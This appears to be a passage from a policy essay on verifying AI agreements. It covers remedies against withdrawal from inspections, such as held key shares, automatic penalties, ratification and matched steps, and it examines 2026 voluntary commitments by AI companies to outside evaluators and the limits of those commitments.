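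**Copies held by a third party** would protect against deletion of the logs. The developer would encrypt each log and send it to a custodian, perhaps in a neutral country, who couldn't read it. The host could still refuse to hand over the key, so the parties could split the key between the host, the inspectors and the custodian, with any two shares enough to open the logs. The inspectors and the custodian could then open them without the host if an agreed condition was met.

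Few governments would like that, because they would be trusting a custodian to resist pressure and burglary for years, and the logs of a leading AI developer would be a prime target for spies. A split key would also take away the host's bargaining power. It would be easier to ask for a custodian who only prevents deletion.

**Automatic consequences** would penalize withdrawal from the first day. For example, chip deliveries could stop whenever 24 consecutive hashes failed to arrive, and resume once reporting did. No government would have to risk a diplomatic quarrel by starting the process, as the E3 had to with snapback. But power cuts and software faults also interrupt reporting, so an automatic penalty can start a crisis that nobody intended. A short grace period and a way to suspend the penalty would help, but they would also give a cheat a day or two.

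Negotiators could also insist on **ratification before benefits**, so that a country received no chips or sanctions relief until its legislature had approved the inspections. That would prevent the kind of exit that provisional application gave Iran. But it might also prevent an agreement, because a US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. AI could change a great deal while governments waited for that vote. Ratification also doesn't guarantee that inspectors can stay. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, though both it and the United States had ratified the treaty.

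**Matched steps** are probably the most practical of these remedies. Each side makes a concession that would take about as long to reverse as the one it receives. If a country destroyed 100,000 chips in exchange for cameras, it would lose $2.5 billion of equipment at $25,000 a chip, while the other side could disconnect the cameras in an afternoon. If both countries put 100,000 chips under seal instead, either could get them back within weeks, and each could respond to cheating in roughly the same way. They could move on to destroying chips after a year or two of successful checks. The drawback is that progress is slow, since each small step brings only a small benefit and gives either side another chance to stall.

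### The voluntary commitments of 2026

AI companies have already begun making revocable monitoring concessions, though to the public rather than to a rival state. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

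Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fails when it comes to withdrawal, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic chose to work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

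Anthropic published the terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

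These terms address a worry about censorship but not Gyges's objection. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would keep its published assessments but could no longer follow new training runs or question staff. Its six employees would be hard to replace with written reports, because much of their value lies in noticing things the company had not thought to mention. The public would at least probably hear about it if the arrangement ended openly.

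A company can also reduce access without ending it. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Anthropic is now developing a system with three levels of access. METR has the highest level, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's approval to publish.

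Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, even if no one revokes the evaluators' access.

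Evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they evaluate is another weak point. Anthropic will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A firm with both ties could lose more than the evaluation contract if it published an unwelcome finding.

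The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more companies but commits them to less. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one and still claim to comply. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

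Anthropic has already withdrawn one major safety commitment. Because of competition, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more broadly against pausing, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

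The pledge limited development and was not a monitoring measure, but its withdrawal resembles Iran's in that Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what others might do while it kept its word. That argument is serious and applies to almost any promise that one competitor makes alone. It also means that the pledge was least likely to hold in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

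A collective commitment would partly meet the objection. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for leading AI developers, describes four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause together under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

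Amodei now also wants legislation. The November essay lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. If Congress passed such a law, a company could no longer remove its evaluators by rewriting a policy document. But a government that had opened the same data centres to foreign inspectors could still bar the inspectors from returning.
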